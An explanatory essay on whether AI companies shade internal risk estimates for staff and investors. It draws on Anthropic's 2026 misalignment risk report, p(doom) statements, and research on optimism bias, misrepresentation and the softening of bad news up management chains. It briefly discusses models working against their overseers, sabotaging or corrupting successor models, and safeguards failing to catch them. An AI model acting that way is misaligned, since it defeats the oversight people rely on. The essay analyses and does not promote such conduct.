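# Do AI Developers Shade Their Internal Risk Estimates? Staff Morale, Investor Confidence and Honest Reporting

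## What an internal risk estimate is and who hears it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems also judge how dangerous those systems are. A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely a system is to cause a given harm, expressed in numbers or in words such as "low". Researchers inside the company usually make the estimate, and managers use it when deciding whether to release a model. Some version of it eventually reaches directors, other employees, investors, regulators and the public.

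Leaders of AI companies need their internal risk estimates to be right because they act on them. They also need staff to keep working and investors to keep funding them, and a frightening estimate could drive both away. This gives leaders a motive to shade the estimate, which means giving an audience a more comfortable estimate than the one they hold, by misstatement, omission or emphasis. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether leaders do this, partly because people use "AI risk" for several different quantities.

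Two statements from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show the difficulty. On August 14, 2026, it published a report on the catastrophic risk from its own models. The report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in the previous assessment, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment is, roughly, an AI system working against what the people responsible for it want or would accept. Less than four weeks later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted both men.

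Both statements can be sincere, because they describe different things. Anthropic's rating covers the risk from two of its models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, as of July 15, 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. It includes harm those models might do by corrupting their successors, but not harm that later models might do by themselves. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, systems that nobody has built, and the whole world, where another company's model could cause the deaths. He himself called current risks low, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. TMTPost's Chinese news item *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年"灭绝人类"概率超10%* adds that his real worry was superintelligence, which he expects to come from AI systems that improve themselves.

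Someone can honestly call today's extinction risk low and still think the risk over the next decade is appalling. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year after that. The chance is then about 5% in the tenth year alone and about 10% over the whole decade. These numbers are only an illustration, not Hubinger's or Anthropic's estimates.

Hubinger has worked on both kinds of judgment. He was one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk from the models then in use was "very low, but not fully negligible". Readers easily miss how narrow such a conclusion is. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic amended the text to make clear that it was about failures like those found in that model,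 "not all future alignment risks".

### Kinds of estimate

Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such figures used to circulate mainly among specialists, but by September 2026 lawmakers, investors and millions of other people were reading odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). These figures are hard to compare. Someone who counts a permanent loss of human control as doom will give a higher number than someone who counts only extinction, even if both make the same predictions about what will happen. Nobody can check a p(doom) against a record of similar cases either, because the event can happen at most once.

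A rating in a risk report comes out of a more explicit argument. In the August report Anthropic's staff divided misalignment into types and treated the expected harm from each type as a product:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

They then argued for a verbal grade, such as "very low" or "somewhat low", on most of the terms. Because the terms are multiplied together, one small term is enough to make the overall estimate small. So a rating of "low" may mean that the models behave well, that they are too weak to do much damage, or that the company would catch them in time. The reason matters because a rating based on the models' weakness stops being valid as they improve.

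Calling a risk "low" also requires a threshold to compare it with. Risk managers call this a risk tolerance, a level of risk that an organization commits not to exceed. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. They found no AI developer that had set an explicit tolerance. Without one, two honest people who agree on the probability can still describe it differently, and a leader can switch from "moderate" to "low" without changing their beliefs about the risk.

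Companies also set thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. In the scheme that Campos and colleagues propose, a developer picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and sets a level for it. If a model reaches that level, the developer must show that its safeguards have reached a matching level. The danger level and the developer's risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it has chosen to accept, together determine how strong the safeguards must be.

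Whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore a separate question from how dangerous it is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Companies can also change their thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noticed that Anthropic's new threshold for novel biological weapons covers only whether a model can "substitute for the scarce human expertise", and worried about the routes this leaves out. Such a change may alter whether a model counts as having crossed the threshold, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

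Schedules and capability forecasts state when a system will be able to do something, such as carry out AI research without human help. They don't mention harm, but most long-range risk estimates, including Hubinger's, depend on one because it determines how much time is left to make such systems safe. These forecasts also prove right or wrong within months or a few years, so they are the best place to look for consistent bias. However, capabilities have become harder to measure. Anthropic wrote in the August report that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in its models' capabilities, and that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports.

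### Audiences

A manager wants to know whether to release a model next month, and an employee whether to keep working at the company. An investor wants to know what could destroy the company's value, and a regulator whether it has followed the rules. These questions call for different estimates, so even an honest leader will give each audience a different answer. To keep the answers consistent, Campos and colleagues recommend a chain of responsibility in which one named person owns each risk, the board oversees senior managers' decisions about it, and auditors free from the team's pressures can challenge those decisions.

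The audiences also see different documents. For its review of the automated-research section, METR received a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data, while Anthropic removed some passages from the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to redact that review or veto its publication, and did neither. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request its own outside review. Mowshowitz observed that it had not done so for this report.

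Most people hear only what journalists pick out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* complained that most coverage had led with the misalignment rating. In its view, the most serious disclosure was that Anthropic had run contractors' conversations for eleven months without the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic had included this in its report, so readers who never heard of it missed something important because newspapers left it out.

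### Three explanations for a gap, and how to tell them apart

When a public risk estimate looks too low, the simplest explanation is that the speaker believes it. Optimism bias is psychologists' term for a sincere tendency to expect better outcomes than the record of similar cases supports. Showing this bias requires private notes or messages in which the speaker gives the same figure, and a series of past forecasts that were also too optimistic, since a single miss could be bad luck.

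Selective emphasis is harder to prove, because every sentence may be true. A chief executive could tell staff that the current models are low-risk, as the tests found, and leave out a private view that models may be uncontrollable in three years. An investigator would have to establish what the executive knew and left out, and give some reason to think staff would have judged differently had they heard it. Nobody can mention everything, so a short answer to a narrow question is not evidence of concealment.

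Knowing misstatement means giving a figure that one does not believe. Scholars of large projects call it strategic misrepresentation when the aim is to win approval, money or effort. Proving it requires a record from the time of what the speaker believed, such as a memo, a message or minutes that contradict what the speaker told the audience. A former colleague's memory years later is much weaker evidence.

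Lying about a risk estimate and sincerely believing a wrong one call for different remedies. A rule that requires leaders to disclose what they believe won't correct a sincere mistake, and training in forecasting won't stop a leader from lying.

Comparing what the same person told different audiences about the same risk at the same time can expose both kinds of shading, selective emphasis and knowing misstatement. The statements must come from one person because colleagues can simply disagree. The Anthropic contrast doesn't meet this condition, and it also involves different risks. The statements must come from the same time because people change their minds. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and in 2023 that he did not think people would all go extinct. By September 2026 he was among the OpenAI leaders who, in Axios' words, said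 AI was "speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase". Both his incentives and the technology changed over those years, so these statements can't show which of the two changed what he said.

In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while "the same people express fear privately". This is the right comparison for detecting shading, because it covers what the same people say to two audiences in the same period. But the passage names no one and gives neither version of what they said, so although it is testimony that shading happens, no one can check it yet.

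### Whether warnings of doom are marketing

Many critics suspect AI leaders of making the danger sound greater than they think it is, the reverse of the suspicion discussed so far. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media and culture at Boston College, argues that a company seeking an enormous valuation has to be selling an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. He considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) likewise holds that such stories win press coverage and impress investors. Other critics suspect the companies of inviting regulation that only the largest of them could cope with.

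Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who used it to mean criticism that feeds hype and feeds on it. Seymour also explains that people who fear the technology keep building it because they believe careless developers will get there first if conscientious ones hold back. The same belief would make a good recruiting pitch to researchers who care about safety, since it matters more who does the work when the danger is greater.

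There are several reasons to doubt that these warnings are marketing. Coxon insisted that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up his job to write it. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, which a company would be unlikely to say in an advertisement. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the extinction scenarios are fantasy but values Coxon's thread for what it reveals about the beliefs of people at OpenAI and Anthropic. If doom sold products, more companies would probably use it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have all dismissed such fears over the years, and their companies did very well out of AI. Serazio himself studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, where companies control the message,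 and the themes he reports are entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency.

These replies answer the charge that the warnings are insincere, but the more careful critics do not make that charge. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, and Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. The critics' claim is about the effect of the warnings, and a sincere warning can still raise a share price. To show that someone exaggerates the danger, a critic would need the reverse of the earlier comparison, a private estimate lower than the public one, and none of these essays offers that.

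The argument does undermine the assumption that a company always benefits from reassuring people about risk. A developer can gain from alarm about the distant future, which makes its technology look important, and from reassurance about the present, which lets customers buy the current product. Anthropic's report and Hubinger's post together gave the public that combination in 2026. Honest people would also say both things if they thought the risk was small today and growing fast.

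## How optimism enters an estimate before anyone reports it

Optimism can make a risk estimate too low before its author shows it to anyone. Leaders who pass that estimate on faithfully are being honest but still understate the risk. Most of what psychologists know about this optimism comes from comparing people's forecasts for their own projects with what happened.

### The inside view and the outside view

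In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. About a year into the work, he asked everyone on the team to estimate in writing how many months a draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert, visibly uncomfortable, said that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate of 30 months or less.

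Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and a LessWrong post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, reprints the passage. Taking the inside view means forecasting from a plan's details, such as the remaining steps and how long each should take, while taking the outside view means starting from the record of similar projects. Kahneman and Lovallo attribute overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view, which comes naturally because people tend to treat each problem as unique.

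The team finished about eight years later. Kahneman, writing in McKinsey Quarterly, called the accuracy of the expert's forecast "surely a fluke". He claimed only that the outside view, with a well-chosen set of comparable cases, makes a forecast roughly right. Nobody on the team had disputed the expert's figures, but they stopped discussing them and carried on because, as Kahneman and Lovallo put it, "facing the facts can be intolerably demoralizing".

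A company's argument that its AI models are safe is mostly an inside view, based on details of its own models and safeguards. Anthropic's staff reached their August 2026 rating this way. An outside view would start from a record of how often similar arguments had failed. No such record exists for human extinction, but a company can keep one for smaller claims, such as designers' predictions of how well a safeguard will work.

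### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested this by asking 37 Canadian psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. Four students had not finished two semesters later. The other 33 predicted that they would take 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5.

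Fewer than a third of the 37 students finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. The researchers had also asked for a date on the assumption that "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished by that date. Still, students who predicted they would take longer tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A company could likewise rank its risks in the right order and underestimate all of them.

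To check whether the students only wanted to look good, Buehler and colleagues ran a second study with 104 students and told some of them that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. On average, the participants were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, but they finished only 37% of them on time. However, a comment under the LessWrong post *Planning Fallacy* quotes Wikipedia on an experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. Both results may hold, since knowing that a researcher will check your answer is different from answering anonymously.

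In a third study, students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were about possible problems, and only 1% were about past problems. The students could remember missing earlier predictions when asked, but they attributed their own lateness to temporary, one-off causes more than they did a friend's.

In the fourth study, some students recalled when they usually finished assignments, but their predictions were still too optimistic. Others also had to describe how they could finish the new assignment at their usual time. Of that group, 60% finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of students who got no such prompt. Yet their predictions were no closer on average to when they actually finished, because the ones that were too long now balanced the ones that were too short.

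Buehler and colleagues then had other students predict how long the unprompted group would take. The group had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5, which was too pessimistic, and their error was slightly larger than the group's. An outside reviewer who estimates a higher risk than the company does may also be too pessimistic, so the disagreement alone doesn't show who is right.

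Teams rather than individuals usually write risk assessments, and this may increase the optimism. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, reported two later studies in which Buehler and other colleagues found that business students were even more overoptimistic about finishing times when they worked in groups.

These experiments concern predicting when work such as a thesis will be finished, which is very different from estimating the danger of an AI system. The closest match in an AI company is a forecast of when safety research will be ready. If researchers expect to have a method for controlling a more capable model in two years but overrun by the same proportion as the thesis students, they will take about three years and three months. A risk estimate that assumed two years would then be too low. The planning fallacy can also raise a risk estimate, by leading people to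 expect powerful systems too early from the company's capability research.

### Cost estimates in transport projects

Students lose little by being wrong about a deadline, but people who forecast the cost of a railway may benefit from a low figure. Researchers have argued for two decades over whether these forecasters lie.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the actual construction costs of 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects, worth $90 billion in 20 countries, with the estimates decision makers had when they approved them. After adjusting for inflation, costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Overruns had not shrunk over the previous 70 years.

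Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the best explanation for low cost estimates was strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying". They argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and get smaller as methods improve. They granted that sincere optimism would also produce one-sided errors, but found it hard to believe that a whole profession could go on fooling itself for 70 years when low estimates helped get projects approved and hardly anyone was penalized for being wrong.

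Flyvbjerg and colleagues also drew on Martin Wachs's interviews with people involved in planning American public transport. In case after case, planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's forecast costs and raised its forecast passenger numbers because a local politician wanted it built. This is much better evidence of lying than the overruns are, because it comes from the forecasters. But Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues said they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

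One of their examples is the prospectus for Eurotunnel's 1987 public share sale. The directors of Eurotunnel, the company that owns the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10% "would be a reasonable allowance" for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this deception, but they cite no memo or minutes showing that the directors expected higher costs, so the directors may have believed their own plan.

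#### Sincere bias

In a 2003 article for executives, Lovallo and Kahneman attributed overoptimistic forecasts to sincere error. Flyvbjerg (2003) replied in *Delusions of Success* that they had underrated "the Machiavelli factor", the deliberate distortion of forecasts to get ventures started. He argued that executives who have fooled themselves will want to know how similar projects turned out, while those who distorted their forecasts on purpose have little reason to look.

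His argument assumes that sincere people learn from their mistakes, but students don't always seem to. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected, yet students kept making optimistic predictions. It is harder to explain how a profession with decades of published costs could do the same.

The two camps have since moved closer together. In 2009 Flyvbjerg and Lovallo joined Massimo Garbuio to write *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, which considers the two explanations together. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) describes them as complementary and often hard to separate in practice.

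#### Selection

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that overruns can occur even when nobody is biased. Suppose ten roads will each cost $100 million, and honest engineers' estimates range from $80 million to $120 million. A government that can afford only a few roads picks the ones with the lowest estimates. Nearly all of those go over budget, because their engineers happened to guess low.

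In one model of project selection, payoff forecasts are right on average across all proposed projects. But decision makers prefer projects with high forecasts, so the forecasts for the projects they choose are too high on average. This overestimate grows as they become choosier.

To estimate how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors to simulate forecasts, and picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, costs overran and benefits fell short by about 15% on average. When it was 50%, the average overrun and shortfall were each about 30%. Studies of real projects have found average overruns of between 0% and 50%, so selecting among honest forecasts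 could account for figures of that size.

This defeats the argument that honest errors must balance out among finished projects. It only partly answers the argument that forecasts did not improve in 70 years. Unbiased forecasters have no bias to unlearn, but if their methods had become more precise, their estimates should have scattered less and the overruns should have shrunk. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

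Selection can bias AI risk estimates too. Suppose a company assesses several versions of a model and releases the one that looks safest. That version will tend to be one whose risk the assessors underestimated, so the published estimates will be too low on average even if every assessor is honest and unbiased. A stricter standard for release would make the underestimate larger, but it would still be worth having because the versions that pass would on average be safer than the ones that fail.

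#### Changes in scope

The harshest criticism of Flyvbjerg's work is Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* describes their distinction between "psycho-strategists" such as Flyvbjerg and "evolutionists", who say that costs rise because the project changes between conception and completion. For example, planners of the Blue Line railway in Los Angeles added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences during the project, so the finished line included work they had not originally priced.

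Flyvbjerg and colleagues had answered this objection in 2002. They said that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work that they will have to pay for later, then add it a slice at a time, a practice known as "salami tactics". Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure overruns from the budget when contracts are signed, which usually makes the overruns smaller. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied that this is the right baseline for judging contractors but can't show whether the people who approved a project were well informed.

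They are right, but a misleading estimate at approval may still be an honest mistake. The 2002 study had rejected optimism as a primary cause, but the 2018 reply names "behavioral bias" as the root cause and covers both deliberate and accidental underestimation. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) disputed sincere bias as an explanation too, arguing that the evidence for the planning fallacy as a cause of overruns rests on flawed methods.

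### Who joins the company

Selection can also change the average estimate inside a company. Suppose that candidates for jobs at an AI company hold a range of views about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Their estimates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 10% and 30%. Only candidates with estimates below 20% accept a job. For a bell curve cut in half at its mean, the average of the lower half is

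mean − 0.798 × standard deviation = 20 − 0.798 × 10 ≈ 12%

The average estimate among staff is 8 points lower than among candidates, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. An employee who asks colleagues for a second opinion will find that most of them agree.

A company that recruits people because they worry about AI selects for higher risk estimates. If only candidates with estimates above 20% join, the staff average is about 28%. If everyone above 30% then left in protest, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the average among those who stayed would fall to just under 25%. We can't tell from these figures who is right about the danger, because the candidates' average of 20% could itself be far too high or too low.

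Real recruits probably also differ in how much they trust the company. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous has a good reason to join a developer if they believe its work will reduce the danger. A developer seen this way would attract people who are pessimistic about AI in general but optimistic about their employer's safeguards. They might sincerely give a high p(doom) and call the risk from their own models low. Like a fast-growing risk, this selection could explain the pattern at Anthropic in 2026 even if everyone reported honestly. Asking the same questions of people who accepted and people who declined job offers would show whether selection plays a part.

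### Pay and shares

People may also come to believe what it is in their interest to believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People judge evidence more kindly when it supports a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes optimistic entrepreneurs who misread the risks they run and so "often believe they are prudent, even when they are not".

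Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested the effect of money in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and their pay depended on the settlement they negotiated. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs guessed higher than the defendants, even though a close guess earned a bonus. The gap was much smaller when people learned their role only after reading the file, which suggests that having a side affected how they read it.

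AI researchers who hold shares in their employer are in a similar position, because they know which conclusion would help the company before they see the evidence. Unlike the players, they have months to check their work and colleagues who can contradict them. But those colleagues often hold shares too, so they may have the same bias.

It is less obvious which way owning shares would bias an employee's estimate. Alarm about the distant future can help a developer, but alarm about its current model cannot, so if owning shares biases employees at all, it should lower their estimates of present risk more than their p(doom). Shareholders have some reason to want the truth, since their shares would be worthless after an extinction. That reason is weak for an employee, whose private opinion hardly changes the chance of extinction and who will find it much easier to stay in the job if that opinion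 is comforting.

To test whether owning shares makes employees more optimistic about risk, researchers could compare people hired just before and just after a jump in the company's valuation. The two groups would have joined for much the same reasons but would have very different amounts of money at stake. Comparing employees who own many shares with those who own few would be a weaker test, because the largest holders often joined early and may have been more optimistic from the start.

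## How bad news is softened on its way up to leaders

A researcher who avoids all these biases and reaches an alarming estimate still has to report it, usually to a manager, who tells a more senior manager. Anyone along the way can make the news sound better than it is. Most of the research on why people do this comes from outside AI.

### The MUM effect

The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people to compare deodorants. While each participant was working, an experimenter came in with a message for Glenn Lester, who had not arrived yet. The message was that Lester had to call home immediately for some very good news or, in other sessions, very bad news. The experimenters left, and an actor playing Lester walked in.

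*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester he had a message. Of those with good news, 82% also told him it was good, but only 26% of those with bad news told him it was bad, even though he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, short for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

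Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague put participants in a waiting room with two other people, one of whom was expecting news. If the person not expecting news came back first, 85% of participants said whether the news was good or bad. If the person expecting news came back first, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. Similarly, an AI researcher might tell a friend on another team that a model looks dangerous but give a milder account to the manager whose launch depends on the model.

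Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give people their test results. Participants who believed that the test-taker could see them were much slower to give bad results than good ones, but those who believed they were out of sight gave both equally quickly. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate to avoid looking callous. A field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, provides evidence against this explanation. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities, and strangers returned more of the postcards with good news even though they could have stayed anonymous. The difference appeared only when the message was important, and it did not appear in Madrid.

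*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) found that people also hesitate to share bad news because they don't want to distress the listener. It analyzed answers from 309 students who imagined that they had seen a close friend's exam result. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their reluctance to tell the friend at 5.4 for a fail and 2.3 for a pass. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame or of seeming insensitive. But the students only imagined the situation, and people may prefer to think of their silence as kind. The motive matters to a company because anonymous reporting would protect a messenger's reputation but would not spare the boss's feelings.

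People can also soften bad news by disputing it. For *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), Dibble filmed participants giving a friend or a stranger the score from a fake test. The participants questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. Tests of AI models often have flaws, so an evaluator's doubts about one may be reasonable. But an evaluator who raises such doubts only when a model does badly is still shading the results.

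The effect may be weaker when reporting is someone's job. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The students most often delivered refusals face to face, although the researchers had expected them to avoid doing so. However, giving bad news to subordinates is easier than giving it to a boss.

### Organizational silence

The MUM effect is one person's reluctance to give another bad news. In 2000 Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management researchers at New York University, proposed a model of how a whole workforce stops raising problems. They called this organizational silence and attributed it to a shared belief among staff that speaking up is useless or dangerous.

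Morrison and Milliken explain in *Sounds of Silence* that the softening starts with managers who fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates, whose criticism they find less credible and more threatening than a superior's. Many such managers also believe that employees are self-interested, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. They therefore keep decision-making to themselves, rarely survey staff, and seek opinions mainly from people likely to agree with them.

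Employees then interpret this behavior together. If someone criticizes a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the criticism was the cause, whether or not it was. If managers ignore a few suggestions, staff may conclude that they ignore all of them. Leaders who hear no objections can mistake the silence for consensus. Banning punishment for speaking up would not be enough to fix this, because staff have little reason to give a warning if they expect nobody to act on it.

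Morrison and Milliken built the model from earlier research and did not test it as a whole. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. They also found that 85% of the people they interviewed (40 people, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*) had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. The 85% includes anyone who kept quiet even once in their career, and it doesn't show how many serious problems went unreported.

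### Status reports on software projects

Software projects offer a closer comparison with AI risk reporting, because an expert tells a superior about the state of a technical system and the news may delay a launch. The best-known figures come from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007), which suggests that managers bias 60% of their reports on high-risk projects, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. About 40% of reports would then be too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic.

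These figures are less reliable than they look. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), written for executives, says they came from reviewing the records of 56 experienced project managers. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, an academic article by the same researchers from the same year, says they came from a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. It adds that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens.

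The evidence is better on what makes people willing to report trouble. *Pitfalls* draws on 14 studies, including experiments, surveys and interviews. People were less likely to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault or that there was still time to fix it. When the researchers asked project managers about an imaginary failing project, trust in their supervisor had the largest effect on their willingness to report it. In a survey about real projects, managers who had less trust in the executive in charge also misreported more, although a survey can't show which came first.

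Managers gave rosier reports to executives with more influence over their careers, and were less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior executive had repeatedly championed. One interviewee said that telling such an executive to cancel the project would be "career suicide". *Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, found more bias in reports on large, important or poorly controlled projects. A new flagship AI model is a large, important project, and the chief executive is likely to champion it.

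Closer inspection doesn't necessarily make reports more honest. Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people for *Dynamics* about nine projects in one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's funding. Some teams thought the board's auditors were unfair and became defensive. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the teams more defensive still. But the board oversaw all nine projects, so the study can't show whether the teams would have been more honest without the board.

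Even an accurate report may make no difference. Many auditors told the researchers that executives played down their warnings or ignored them. In one experiment, participants were more likely to disregard bad news from someone without an official reporting role such as auditor or risk manager.

### What happens over several layers

Suppose a warning has to pass through four managers, and each passes it on unsoftened with probability 0.8. If they act independently, the chance that it reaches the top intact is

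0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096, or about 41%

If a warning passes through four managers, and each has a four in five chance of passing it on unchanged, most warnings will be weakened by the time they reach the leader. Risk estimates can shrink in the same way. If each manager lowers the estimate they receive by a fifth, a 10% risk reaches the leader as about 4%. The Decision Lab suggests that repeated softening helps explain the gap between engineers' and leaders' risk estimates at NASA around the time of the Challenger disaster.

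Managers at one company don't act independently, because they share a boss, a culture and often a deadline. Suppose half of all warnings are routine and half are embarrassing. Each of the four managers passes on every routine warning unsoftened, but passes on an embarrassing one unsoftened with probability 0.6, so the average for each manager is still 0.8. All the routine warnings reach the top intact, but only 13% of the embarrassing ones do, which makes about 56% overall. In the extreme case, all four managers soften exactly the same fifth of the warnings, and 80% arrive intact.

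When managers soften the same warnings, less is lost overall, but the leader may be worse informed about danger. A leader who receives every routine warning but only one in eight of the embarrassing ones has good reason to think reporting works well.

More warnings are softened overall when managers soften different ones. One manager may play down anything that would delay a launch, while another may play down anything that could lead to a lawsuit. If no two of the four managers soften the same warning, each softens a different fifth of the warnings, and only 20% reach leaders intact.

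A leader who reacts badly to warnings can make all four managers more cautious at once about passing them on. If each manager's probability of passing on a warning intact falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the share of warnings that reach the leader intact falls from 41% to 13%. A rate of 0.6 is plausible, since it would result if managers at every level slanted 40% of their reports optimistically, as in the figures from Snow and colleagues.

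If the researcher also sends the warning through a second, independent chain of four managers, the chance that at least one intact copy reaches the leader rises from 41% to 65%. The gain is smaller if managers in both chains fear the same boss, and when the two reports conflict, the leader still has to believe the more alarming one.

### What this predicts for AI companies

Campos and colleagues, who proposed a risk management system for AI developers, warn that managers at each level of these companies have an incentive to report good news rather than bad. Senior managers may then receive "only a small fraction" of what they need to know about risk, and so consistently underestimate it. Campos and colleagues base this warning on reasoning about incentives and give no measurements from any AI company.

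AI companies may have fewer layers of management than a government department, and staff may be able to post warnings where leaders will read them. But a company with few layers could still lose most of its warnings under enough pressure to launch. If two managers stand between a researcher and the chief executive, and each passes on 80% of warnings intact, 64% reach the chief executive intact. If pressure to launch lowers each manager's rate to 60%, only 36% do, which is less than the 41% that would get through four managers at 80%.

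Deadlines could also encourage people to speak up. In the software studies, employees kept quiet about a problem when they thought they had time to fix it, and that reason for silence disappears as a launch approaches. But by then a delay is most expensive, and leaders least want to hear about one.

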